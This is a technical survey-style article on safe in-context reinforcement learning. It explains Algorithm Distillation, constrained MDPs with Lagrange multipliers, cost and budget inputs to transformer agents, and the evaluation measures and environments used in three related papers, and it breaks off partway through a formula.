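# Safety budgets and cost signals in in-context reinforcement learning

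## How an agent learns from its context, and why that raises a safety problem

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a way for a trained neural network to get better at a new task while its weights stay fixed. Its choices change because it reads a growing record of its own attempts. Safe ICRL also requires the agent to keep the harm it does within a limit its user sets, including during the early attempts, when it is still learning how the task works.

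In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights. The training program runs some episodes, estimates which actions led to higher returns, adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely, and repeats. This takes a great many episodes and usually produces a policy for one task.

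### Improvement with fixed weights

An in-context learner goes through a training phase too, called pretraining, but all weight changes end there. Afterwards the agent faces a new task for a series of $K$ episodes, and its policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(A_t^k \mid S_t^k, H_t^k).$$

Here $\theta$ is the frozen weights, $S_t^k$ and $A_t^k$ are the state and action at step $t$ of episode $k$, and $H_t^k$ is the context, which contains all earlier episodes on this task plus the current one so far. In the first episode the context is almost empty. By the tenth it holds nine complete episodes, so the same network may act quite differently in the same state.

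Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting rise in performance in-context improvement and treat it as the method's defining feature. Having a transformer architecture (a design that lets each prediction draw on any earlier item in a sequence) or being trained on trajectories is not enough for a network to qualify as an in-context reinforcement learner. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose a counterfactual test that pairs one observation with two different valid contexts and checks whether the action probabilities move in the direction each context supports. A network that ignores its context fails this test even if it performs its task well.

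### Algorithm Distillation

The best-known way to build such a network is Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). In Dark Room, one of their test tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find a goal cell. It observes only its own coordinates, so it can locate the goal only by reaching it and receiving a reward of 1.

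The recipe begins with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains from scratch on many separate tasks, each with its own goal cell. For each task the researchers save the whole learning history, from the first aimless episodes to the last competent ones. For Dark Room and a related grid task they collected 2,000 such histories. A transformer then trains on stretches of these histories that span several episodes. At every step it has to predict the action that the learning algorithm took next. With $N$ histories of length $T$, the loss is

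$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to the previous step, $o_t^{(n)}$ the current observation and $a_t^{(n)}$ the action in the log. The loss is low when the network puts high probability on the logged action. This is plain imitation. Rewards appear among the inputs, but nothing in the formula asks the network to collect them.

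The agent improves in context because of the order of its training data. In a learning history, each episode tends to be a little better than the ones before it, so to predict the next actions accurately, the network has to predict slightly better behaviour than the behaviour in its context. When it is deployed on an unseen task, the network fills the context with its own episodes. It predicts slightly better behaviour and acts on that prediction, then the new episode is added to the context and the process repeats.

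Two of the original experiments support this explanation. Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on expert episodes, which show no learning progress, and in most settings it failed to explore or improve. When they varied the context length, in-context learning began to appear at about one episode but needed two to four episodes to become near-optimal. This makes sense if the network has to compare attempts to detect progress.

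What the network computes when it does this remains unsettled. The usual hypothesis is that its forward pass (the calculation from input to action) runs some reinforcement learning algorithm. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive an idealised version. A network that minimises the loss perfectly satisfies

$$\pi_{\theta^*}(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\,P(a_t \mid x_t, M),$$

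where $x_t$ is the context together with the current observation and $M$ ranges over the training tasks. In words, the network weighs up which task it is probably in and then acts as the original algorithm would have acted there. Trained networks may not live up to this. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested a related family, decision-pretrained transformers, which learn to predict the optimal action from a context instead of the next action in a learning history. On simple bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs, an ideal Bayesian learner would give the same answer if someone shuffled the record. The transformers did not, even when their decisions scored about as well as a Bayesian method's. One variant trained on next-step prediction, much as Algorithm Distillation does,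 failed as well. So the formula is a useful picture of the method but a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

### Where the method stands, and the alternative

Four years on, Algorithm Distillation is more a baseline than a leading method. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) points out a known weakness, which is that the network imitates the teacher's faults along with its progress. The imitation loss is another weakness. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) kept the transformer and the logged data but trained the network to estimate future reward instead of to imitate the teacher. This improved performance by about 30% on average across more than 150 datasets from grid and simulated-robot tasks. Imitation did slightly better only in a few of the smallest settings.

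Scaling has helped less than one might hope. *Vintix* (2025) trained a distillation model across several domains and reported self-correction on training tasks, with preliminary evidence that the model could adapt to altered versions of those tasks. Its successor, *Vintix II*, by Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), describes the earlier model's performance on unseen tasks as limited and switches to a decision-pretrained transformer, with 209 training tasks and 46 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, the new model outperformed the earlier one by 63% on one robot-manipulation benchmark and by 4% on a set of locomotion tasks. However, both models had expert demonstrations in their context, which is easier than learning from their own mistakes. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), which studies the same ability in large language models, most work in the field still uses small models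 trained from scratch in games or robotics.

The main alternative to distillation is reinforcement pretraining. It has no teacher and usually no stored histories. The network plays many different tasks with its context as input, and a standard reinforcement learning loss,

$$\text{Loss}_{\text{RL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t^k, H_t^k)\big),$$

changes its weights so that returns go up. If exploring in the first episode pays off in the third, training can reward the exploration, and the network can arrive at a learning procedure that nobody wrote down. The idea predates Algorithm Distillation by several years. The survey by Moeini and colleagues notes that early systems of this kind mostly did well on tasks close to the ones they had trained on, and that training long-context networks this way is prone to instability.

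The choice between the two matters a good deal for safety. A distilled agent can be only as careful as the behavior it learns from its training histories, so the designer influences its safety mainly through the data. Reinforcement pretraining lets the designer include a penalty for harm in the objective, but it requires a simulator in which the agent can do harm freely while it trains.

### Finding a hazard by touching it

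Any agent that learns by trial and error will try some things that turn out badly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of a robot that must never injure people while it explores. They also observed that most training took place in simulation, where errors do little damage. In-context learning removes part of that protection because, although pretraining may happen in a simulator, the agent explores the new task after deployment.

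*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden obstacles to Dark Room, for instance 25 in the 9 × 9 grid. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, and the agent still senses only its own position. Suppose it starts at cell (5, 5), the goal is at (8, 5), and there is an obstacle at (7, 5). In its first episode, the agent happens to walk right three times, so it hits the obstacle and then reaches the goal. From then on, an agent that makes good use of its record can go around the obstacle, in five moves instead of three, and if the detour is clear it will incur no further cost. Its final behaviour is safe, but its behaviour while learning was not. Better use of the context could not have prevented the first collision, because the context held no information about that cell.

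The detour is also risky. Even if it starts through (6, 5), which the agent knows to be clear, it crosses three cells the agent has never visited. Obstacles fill nearly a third of this grid, so if they were evenly spread, a walk over three unexplored cells would hit at least one about two times in three. The only sure way to incur no cost is to stay put, which earns nothing. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), the benchmark suite that accompanied the paper by Ray and colleagues, described the ideal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them. Pretraining can bring an agent closer to that ideal by teaching it where hazards tend to lie or how to search cautiously, but it cannot reveal where they lie in this room.

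Standard Algorithm Distillation logs observations, actions and rewards, but not costs. Stepping onto the obstacle at (7, 5) brings a reward of 0, just as stepping onto (6, 5) does. The agent's record is therefore the same as it would be in a room without that obstacle. A network with fixed weights gives the same action probabilities for the same inputs, so the agent has no reason to take a detour. If anything, improvement makes matters worse, because the three-step route is the fastest way to the reward. The agent will settle on it and, in every episode, incur a cost of 1 that its context does not record.

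### Costs, budgets and the Lagrange multiplier

The standard way to bring harm into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities that govern which state comes next. A CMDP adds a cost function $c(S_t, A_t)$, which produces a second number after each action, and a budget $\delta$ for the total cost of an episode. Writing $G(\tau)$ for the return of an episode $\tau$ and $G_c(\tau)$ for its total cost, the aim is to

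$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau)] \le \delta.$$

Safe ICRL applies this kind of limit to the episodes of a deployment, where it matters whether the limit is on each episode or on their average.

A simpler idea would be to subtract the cost from the reward and carry on as before. The trouble is the exchange rate. If a unit of cost counts for too little, the agent overspends; if it counts for too much, the agent stays at home, and the right rate differs from task to task. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is an exchange rate that adjusts itself. With $J_r$ for expected return and $J_c$ for expected cost, the Lagrangian is

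$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \delta\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives in essentially this form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta\,[J_r - \lambda J_c], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \beta\,(J_c - \delta)]_+ .$$

The first update improves the policy for the current value of $\lambda$, and the second raises $\lambda$ when cost is over budget and lowers it when cost is under. The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the bracket $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ keeps $\lambda$ from going below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

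An invented example shows the mechanism and a flaw in it. Suppose a risky route has return 10 and cost 8, a careful route has return 6 and cost 2, and the budget is 5. The risky route scores $10 - 8\lambda$ and the careful one $6 - 2\lambda$, so the preference switches at $\lambda = 2/3$. Start at $\lambda = 0$ with $\beta = 0.1$, and let the policy switch at once to whichever route scores higher. It takes the risky route for three episodes, exceeding the budget by 3 each time, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9. The careful route now scores higher, but its cost is 3 below the budget, so $\lambda$ drops back to 0.6 and the policy returns to the risky route. The policy then keeps alternating between the two routes. Average cost is exactly 5, as the constraint requires, but every second episode costs 8. Real policies change more gradually, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns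 that this kind of training can oscillate, and researchers have proposed multiplier updates borrowed from control engineering to reduce the oscillation.

PPO-Lagrangian is the usual example of this approach. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It relies on advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) explains that PPO-Lagrangian learns a second value function for cost, computes separate advantages for reward and cost, and combines the two in the policy update. The multiplier changes as described above. PPO-Lagrangian remains a standard baseline. The safe reinforcement learning benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes it alongside plain PPO and a version that treats costs as negative rewards, and trains its baselines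 for 500 million steps.

That figure suggests why PPO-Lagrangian does not by itself solve the in-context problem. The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its safety budget, so violations are part of how the algorithm learns. This is tolerable across millions of simulated steps, but much less so over a few dozen real episodes. The resulting policy is also specific to the conditions it trained in. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on diabetes control in which agents violated safety limits on simulated patients they had not seen in training. However, PPO-Lagrangian does produce learning histories that include costs, which a transformer can imitate.

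### The three papers on safe ICRL

Most of the direct evidence comes from three linked papers. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in September 2025 and later at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, formulates the problem as a CMDP. In that paper, Moeini and colleagues also introduced a reinforcement pretraining method called SCARED and compared it with Safe AD, which is Algorithm Distillation on PPO-Lagrangian histories. The *Latent Q-Barrier* paper of May 2026 adds a check on the agent's actions at deployment. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Kwon, Moeini and colleagues revised Safe AD, which had failed on several tasks, by giving it a different teacher and a Lagrange multiplier that keeps adjusting during deployment. Minjae Kwon, Amir Moeini, Shangtong Zhang and Lu Feng, all at the University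 of Virginia, co-wrote all three papers. The methods, the main baseline and the simulated test tasks therefore come largely from the same people, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

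## Stating the safety limit and measuring whether it is kept

A CMDP limits the expected cost of a single episode. A deployment has $K$ episodes, and the limit can be extended to all of them in more than one way. The three papers use two different versions, and neither quite matches what most people would take a promise to stay within a budget of 5 to mean.

### What the limit permits

Moeini and colleagues set an every-episode limit. The agent should collect as much reward as it can over the whole deployment, while its expected cost fits the budget in each episode separately:

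$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k.$$

In the *Latent Q-Barrier* paper of May 2026, Kwon and colleagues replaced this with an average limit, under which only the mean over all $K$ episodes has to fit. Put another way, the expected total for the deployment may be as high as $K$ budgets:

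$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_c(\tau_1) + \dots + G_c(\tau_K)\big] \le K\delta.$$

Kwon and colleagues returned to the every-episode limit in their November 2026 paper. A promise in the everyday sense is a strict limit, under which $G_c(\tau_k) \le \delta$ must hold in every episode, not just in expectation. An agent that keeps the strict limit also keeps the every-episode limit, and one that keeps the every-episode limit also keeps the average limit, but neither converse holds.

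Suppose the budget is 5 and an agent's first five episodes on some task always cost 12, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 4, so the agent satisfies the average limit. Its first episode still costs more than twice the budget, which breaks both the every-episode limit and the strict one. The average limit lets low costs in later episodes offset high costs in earlier ones, and in a long deployment the offset can be large. A DarkRoom episode lasts at most 30 steps and so costs at most 30. Over 50 episodes with a budget of 5, the average limit allows a total cost of 250. An agent could hit an obstacle at every step of its first eight episodes and still comply, provided the other 42 episodes cost no more than 10 in total. An in-context learner is most likely to exceed the budget at the start, when its context contains the least information.

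The every-episode limit removes that credit, but it still limits only the expected cost, averaged over the agent's random choices and the environment's random responses. With a budget of 5, an agent whose episodes cost 6 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of exactly 5, so it complies even though it exceeds the budget in 83% of its episodes. Because costs are never negative here, Markov's inequality limits how often large overruns can occur. With an expected cost of 5, an episode can cost 10 or more at most half the time, and 50 or more at most one time in ten. Those rates might be tolerable if the cost measures wear on a gearbox, but not if it measures collisions with people.

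A method that tracks the budget during an episode can still limit only the expected cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which concerns learning safe policies from logged data, includes the remaining budget in the agent's state and keeps the agent within a set of states where that budget can still cover future costs. The resulting theorem applies from any point in an episode, not only from the start, which is an improvement. However, it bounds the expected future cost, so an unlucky episode can still exceed the budget.

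An agent can sometimes keep to a strict limit. In a grid world with a positive whole-number budget, it could count its costs and, once the count reached the budget, move only onto cells it already knew to be clear. A running robot cannot stop instantly, so it would have to hold some budget in reserve. None of the learned agents in the three papers is guaranteed to stay within its budget, and Kwon and colleagues state in *Latent Q-Barrier* that their analysis does not certify the safety of the agent in operation.

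### Four measures of cost

The three papers use four ways to summarise the costs of finished episodes, shown here with their values for the deployment whose episodes cost 12, 3, 2, 2 and 1 on a budget of 5.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k G_c(\tau_k)$ | 4 |
| Maximum episode cost | $\max_k G_c(\tau_k)$ | 12 |
| Violation rate | share of episodes with $G_c(\tau_k) > \delta$ | 0.2 |
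| Excess cost | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max(0,\, G_c(\tau_k) - \delta)$ | 1.4 |

An episode that uses up exactly its budget does not count as a violation.

Mean episode cost corresponds to the average limit and is the main safety measure in the *Latent Q-Barrier* paper. Maximum episode cost is much stricter, because it stays within the budget only if every episode in the deployment does. Moeini and colleagues plotted it for a range of budgets. However, they averaged the maxima over the test tasks, so some tasks may have gone over budget even where the average is just under it. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of episodes, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, and it doesn't measure how many episodes went over.

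Kwon and colleagues added the violation rate and excess cost in November 2026. They argue that mean cost is not enough and that earlier work on safe ICRL relied on it. Their criticism is fair, although they overlook the maximum costs in the first paper.

### How often, and by how much

Excess cost combines the frequency of violations with their size. Episodes within the budget contribute zero to it, so only the violating episodes count:

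$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, G_c - \delta)] = \Pr(G_c > \delta)\;\mathbb{E}[G_c - \delta \mid G_c > \delta].$$

Excess cost equals the violation rate times the average overshoot of the violating episodes. In the five-episode example, one episode in five exceeds the limit by 7, so the excess cost is $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$.

Two agents can therefore have the same excess cost but behave quite differently. The November experiments compared Safe AD, retrained on new histories, with A-Lag, which penalizes actions with high predicted cost, making them less likely. A Lagrange multiplier scales this penalty, and Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag with the multiplier held at zero, which switches the penalty off. Each overshoot below is the excess cost divided by the violation rate.

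| Environment | Agent | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 0.356 | 6.1 | 2.17 |
| Ant | A-Lag, multiplier at zero | 0.210 | 7.4 | 1.56 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 0.184 | 12.1 | 2.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 0.123 | 20.0 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag, multiplier at zero | 0.182 | 12.1 | 2.20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 0.158 | 12.6 | 1.99 |

In Ant, A-Lag goes over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by about twice as much, so their excess costs are nearly the same. Budgets in these tasks range from 0 to 15, so an overshoot of 12 is larger than the average budget. For Ant, A-Lag is safer if any overrun ruins the job, but Safe AD is probably safer if one large overrun does more damage than two half its size. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag goes over budget more often than Safe AD but by less, and its excess cost is lower.

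In the Ant rows with the multiplier at zero, A-Lag has no penalty and is trained with the same policy loss as Safe AD, yet it violates the limit in 0.210 of episodes against Safe AD's 0.356. That gap probably reflects chance differences between training runs, since each figure covers 13,500 test episodes but only three trained networks per method. The penalty itself accounts for the smaller drop from 0.210 to 0.184, and it also raises the average overshoot from 7.4 to 12.1. Total excess cost therefore rises by more than 40%, which the violation rate alone doesn't show.

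The Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that also takes return and cost targets as inputs, exceeds the cost limit in 36.4% of Ant episodes, almost the same rate as Safe AD. But its excess cost averages 40.5 over all episodes, compared with 2.2 for Safe AD, so its violating episodes exceed the limit by about 111 on average.

### When every deployment has its own budget

An agent that responds to its budget needs testing at many budgets, but averaging the results can hide violations. For example, an agent might run in two deployments, with budgets of 2 and 14. If every episode costs 6, the mean cost is below the mean budget of 8, even though the agent exceeds its budget in every episode of the first deployment. Another agent, whose episodes cost 1 in the first deployment and 11 in the second, has the same mean cost but never exceeds its budget, so the mean cannot distinguish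 an agent that ignores its budget from one that respects it.

The November results show that mean cost can be a poor guide to how often budgets are exceeded. Each deployment drew its own budget at random, and mean cost is averaged over all deployments. In Ant, Safe AD's mean cost of 5.55 is well below the average budget of 7.5, yet more than a third of episodes violate their budget. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag has a slightly lower mean cost than Safe AD but a higher violation rate.

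The violation rate and excess cost avoid this problem because they compare each episode with the budget of its own deployment, but they don't show which budgets or tasks the violations come from. A violation rate of 0.2 could mean that the agent fails one time in five at every budget, or that it nearly always fails at the smallest budgets and is reliable at the others. The range for the running tasks includes a budget of zero, where any cost is a violation. The first two papers plot cost separately for each budget, which helps, but they average those plots over test tasks. The limit applies to each task separately, and an average that includes easy layouts can hide violations on hard ones.

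### The five environments

All three papers use the same five environments, with some differences in detail. In each environment, the agent has to discover something it cannot sense, and part of that discovery incurs a cost.

PointGoal and CarGoal move the problem in DarkRoom, the grid world with a hidden goal and obstacles, to continuous space. A simulated robot has to drive to a goal while avoiding hazards. It can sense its own motion and orientation but has no working lidar, the laser sensor that would normally detect nearby objects, so it finds the goal by reaching it and the hazards by touching them. An episode's return is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Budgets here range from 10 to 50. In the November tests, Safe AD exceeded its budget in about one PointGoal episode in seven, but by about 30 on average, perhaps because a robot that enters a hazard does not always get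 out quickly.

HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with two and four legs, respectively. They earn reward for running fast but incur cost for exceeding a speed limit, which they cannot sense and which differs from task to task. Because the limit is a single number, an agent that crosses it once learns that it is below the speed it was running at. The agent learns less from a collision in DarkRoom, which reveals only one cell out of dozens.

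### From the centre to the edge

An agent could do well on new tasks simply because they resemble the ones it trained on. Moeini and colleagues illustrate this with a chessboard. If the training goals are all on black squares, a goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by blending routes it already knows. To make the test harder, they changed where things tend to be. In DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal, goals and hazards cluster around the centre of the map during training and towards its edge at test. With $d(x,c)$ for the distance between position $x$ and the centre $c$, the sampling probabilities are

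$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \propto e^{-\alpha\, d(x,c)}, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x) \propto e^{+\alpha\, d(x,c)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The agent starts at the centre, so the goal is usually further away at test than in training, and the ground near the goal is more dangerous. A habit of searching close to the start, which worked well in training, now wastes time.

The size of the shift depends on $\alpha$. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, but they ran their experiments at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the distributions overlap considerably. On a 9 × 9 grid, the goal then falls in the outermost ring of cells a little under one time in five during training and about three times in five at test. Whole layouts differ more than single placements do, because all the obstacles move outwards as well. The test requires more than blending familiar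 routes, but at this setting the two distributions overlap more than the paper's term "out of distribution" suggests.

HalfCheetah and Ant have no map to rearrange, so their test tasks use speed limits that are held out from training but come from the same range as the training limits. An agent that has practised with limits slightly above and below the new one can succeed with behaviour in between. Moeini and colleagues accept that this is the easier test and label it separately, as unseen tasks from the training distribution. It is easier only as a test of generalisation, and controlling a running robot is still hard. The original Safe AD learned DarkRoom but had negative returns in both running tasks.

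### Why scores do not carry over between papers

The environments keep their names from paper to paper while their settings change.

| Setting | Moeini and colleagues, September 2025 | Kwon and colleagues, May 2026 | Kwon and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test budgets, DarkRoom | 1 to 10 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 15 |
| Test budgets, PointGoal and CarGoal | 10 to 50 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 50 |
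| Test budgets, HalfCheetah and Ant | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 15 |
| Speed limit, as a multiple of the default | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Steps per episode, HalfCheetah and Ant | 75 | 200 | 200 |
| Episodes per task: DarkRoom, navigation, running | 50, 20, 20 | 50, 15, 10 | 50, 20, 10 |

DarkRoom grew from a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles in the first paper to a 13 × 13 grid with 50 in the November paper. Roughly 30% of cells are blocked in both, but the larger grid has about twice as many cells to search in the same 30 steps. The same $\alpha$ also has a stronger effect on a larger grid. At 0.5, a cell next to the centre is about 10 times as likely as a corner cell to receive a training goal on the small grid, and about 42 times as likely on the large one. For PointGoal and CarGoal, the November paper uses a milder $\alpha$ of 0.2. The reward also seems to work differently.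 In the first paper, reaching the DarkRoom goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so no return can exceed 1, yet one model in the November paper has an average return of 1.087.

A mean cost of 3 in HalfCheetah therefore means something different over 75 steps with budgets up to 5 than over 200 steps with budgets up to 15. The measures also depend on the number of episodes. If the agent whose episodes cost 12, 3, 2, 2 and 1 ran for five more episodes at a cost of 1 each, its mean cost would fall from 4 to 2.5, its violation rate from 0.2 to 0.1 and its excess cost from 1.4 to 0.7, although its first episode would still have cost 12.

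## Putting costs and the remaining budget into the agent's input

A safe in-context learner needs both a record of past costs and a budget. The recorded costs show where harm has occurred, but the user chooses the budget, so the agent can't learn it from experience with the task. An agent with one collision on record may have good reason to explore boldly on a budget of 10 and cautiously on a budget of 1. The network therefore receives a cost after every action in its history, plus a cost-to-go (CTG) input, which represents the cost still to come. Imitation-based methods usually add a return-to-go (RTG) input, which represents the reward still to be collected.

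Standard Algorithm Distillation leaves collisions out of the agent's record. Including per-step costs adds them, so the network can learn to respond to collisions, though how well it does so depends on its training.

### One format in full

In their November 2026 paper, Kwon and colleagues write each step of experience into the context as four positions, in the order state, action, reward, cost. A position is one item in the sequence that the transformer reads. Each kind of item has its own learned encoder, which turns it into a vector of a common length. RTG and CTG have encoders too, but no positions of their own. Their vectors are simply added to the state's:

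$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{state}} = E_s(S) + E_{\text{RTG}}\big(\psi(\text{RTG})\big) + E_{\text{CTG}}\big(\psi(\text{CTG})\big).$$

Suppose a DarkRoom agent is at cell (6, 5) with an RTG of 1 and a CTG of 10, moves right and hits an obstacle. The state position holds the cell, the RTG and the CTG, and the next three positions hold the move, a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. The following state position holds (7, 5), an RTG of 1 and a CTG of 9.

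The network computes its action at the state position, using only that position and earlier ones in the sequence. The current budget and every earlier outcome are therefore available to it, but during training the logged action it must predict is not. Putting RTG and CTG inside the state position also shortens the sequence from six positions per step to four.

The function $\psi$ is a signed logarithm,

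$$\psi(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\log(1+|z|),$$

which keeps the sign and order of numbers but compresses their range. A single collision costs 1, while an episode in Ant can return more than 300, and $\psi$ maps these to about 0.7 and 5.7. It also spaces small budgets further apart than large ones. Going from 1 to 2 changes the input by 0.41, and going from 14 to 15 changes it by only 0.06. That seems a sensible bias, since one more unit of cost matters most when little budget is left.

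In SCARED, Moeini and colleagues encode the state, action, reward and cost of each step as a single vector, so a sequence of a given length covers four times as many steps as it would with a separate vector for each.

At deployment, the user chooses the starting RTG and CTG. In the November format, the program then subtracts each reward from the RTG and each cost from the CTG, stopping the CTG at zero. While the CTG is above zero, its changes give the same information as the cost positions. For example, a fall from 10 to 9 means a cost of 1. After the CTG reaches zero, only the cost positions show further costs.

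Both inputs return to their starting values when a new episode begins. An agent that incurred a cost of 12 on a budget of 10 starts the next episode with a CTG of 10 again, and only the costs in its history show that it exceeded the budget. This reset suits the every-episode limit better than the average limit, which covers all $K$ episodes together. *Latent Q-Barrier*, by Kwon and colleagues, adopts the average limit but also resets the remaining budget at the start of every episode.

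### Two meanings of cost-to-go

The literature uses "cost-to-go" for two different numbers. One is the realised future cost, meaning the cost that the rest of the episode actually went on to incur. The other is the remaining budget, meaning the original allowance minus the costs paid so far:

$$G_{c,t} = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} C_i, \qquad B_t = \delta - \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_i .$$

Suppose the training data contain a four-step episode with a budget of 10 and costs of 0, 1, 0 and 2.

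| Moment | Cost just paid | Realised future cost | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 3 | 10 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| After step 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The two numbers fall by the same amounts and always differ by 7, the part of the budget that the episode left unspent. At deployment they are indistinguishable, because nobody knows the future cost and the program can only start from the user's number and subtract costs as they occur. The behaviour the network has learned to associate with that number still depends on which of the two it was trained on.

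Labels of realised future cost teach the network to match a cost. In training, episodes that start with a label of 10 cost 10, so a user who enters 10 is asking for behaviour that typically costs 10, even if the task can be done at zero cost. If the labels give the remaining budget instead, the network learns to stay under a limit, provided the teacher kept within its budget. Episodes that start with a label of 10 may then cost 0, 3 or 9, and the network learns what the teacher did with a budget of 10.

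The original Safe AD used realised future cost, and its training data probably made the matching problem worse. In DarkRoom, the histories came from PPO-Lagrangian runs with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5, while the tests used target costs of up to 10. An episode that cost 10 in those histories had exceeded its limit, and probably came from early in training, when the agent was still clumsy. Moeini and colleagues found that Safe AD's total return in DarkRoom was fairly high at low CTG values and drifted down as the CTG rose. A larger budget should never hurt an agent that treats it as a ceiling, since the agent can leave it unspent. But a network that has learned to match costs may well respond to a high CTG by behaving clumsily.

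SCARED's text and pseudocode treat CTG differently. The text defines it as the total future cost and says that it equals the budget $\delta$ at the start of each episode, which would require the costs in every episode to add up to exactly $\delta$. The pseudocode sets CTG to a starting value and subtracts each cost as it occurs, so the input is the remaining budget. It can't be the total future cost, because SCARED trains by acting in a simulator, and the future costs have not yet occurred when the network chooses an action. Unlike the November format, the pseudocode has no floor at zero, so CTG goes negative when an episode's costs exceed its starting value. The pseudocode also draws a starting CTG at random for each series of training episodes, but checks for overspending against a separate, fixed $\delta$. Since the text equates the two, the check is presumably meant to use the drawn value.

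The Q-barrier paper avoids the confusion by giving future cost and the remaining budget separate names. It needs both because its deployment rule predicts the future cost of an action and compares it with the remaining budget. In November, Kwon and colleagues kept the name CTG but stated that it means the remaining budget, not the cost still to come. Their RTG is still the reward that the logged episode went on to collect. The agent in the newer Safe AD therefore aims to match its reward input and keep its cost under its cost input.

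The November version's better results in HalfCheetah and CarGoal may therefore be due partly to the new labels, and not only to the new teacher, tasks and training settings.

### Targets that cannot both be met

A user who sets both the RTG and the CTG can request a combination that no agent can achieve. For example, if obstacles completely surround the goal in DarkRoom, no agent can reach it at zero cost, so an RTG of 1 and a CTG of 0 are incompatible. The network still outputs an action, but its training data contain no example of such a pair, and the imitation loss does not determine whether it will give up the reward or exceed the budget.

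In-context learning makes the problem harder because which pairs are possible depends on facts about the task that nobody knows yet. In HalfCheetah, for example, the agent can easily get a high return at zero cost if the hidden speed limit is high, but not if it is low. A reasonable pair can also become impossible partway through an episode, for example if an early collision uses up the budget before the agent has found the goal.

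SCARED has no RTG input, which Moeini and colleagues say avoids having to work out which pairs of return target and cost budget are feasible. Reinforcement pretraining does not need an RTG input because its loss already pushes the return up, which an imitation loss does not do. In its own tests, SCARED's return rises with its budget. Moeini and colleagues also had to thin out Safe AD's long learning histories to fit them into the context, and they used RTG labels to help the network distinguish early, middling and expert episodes.

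At test time they tied Safe AD's reward target to its budget with a fixed rule,

$$\text{RTG} = \max\Big\{0.1,\; \frac{\text{CTG}}{\text{CTG}_{\max}}\Big\},$$

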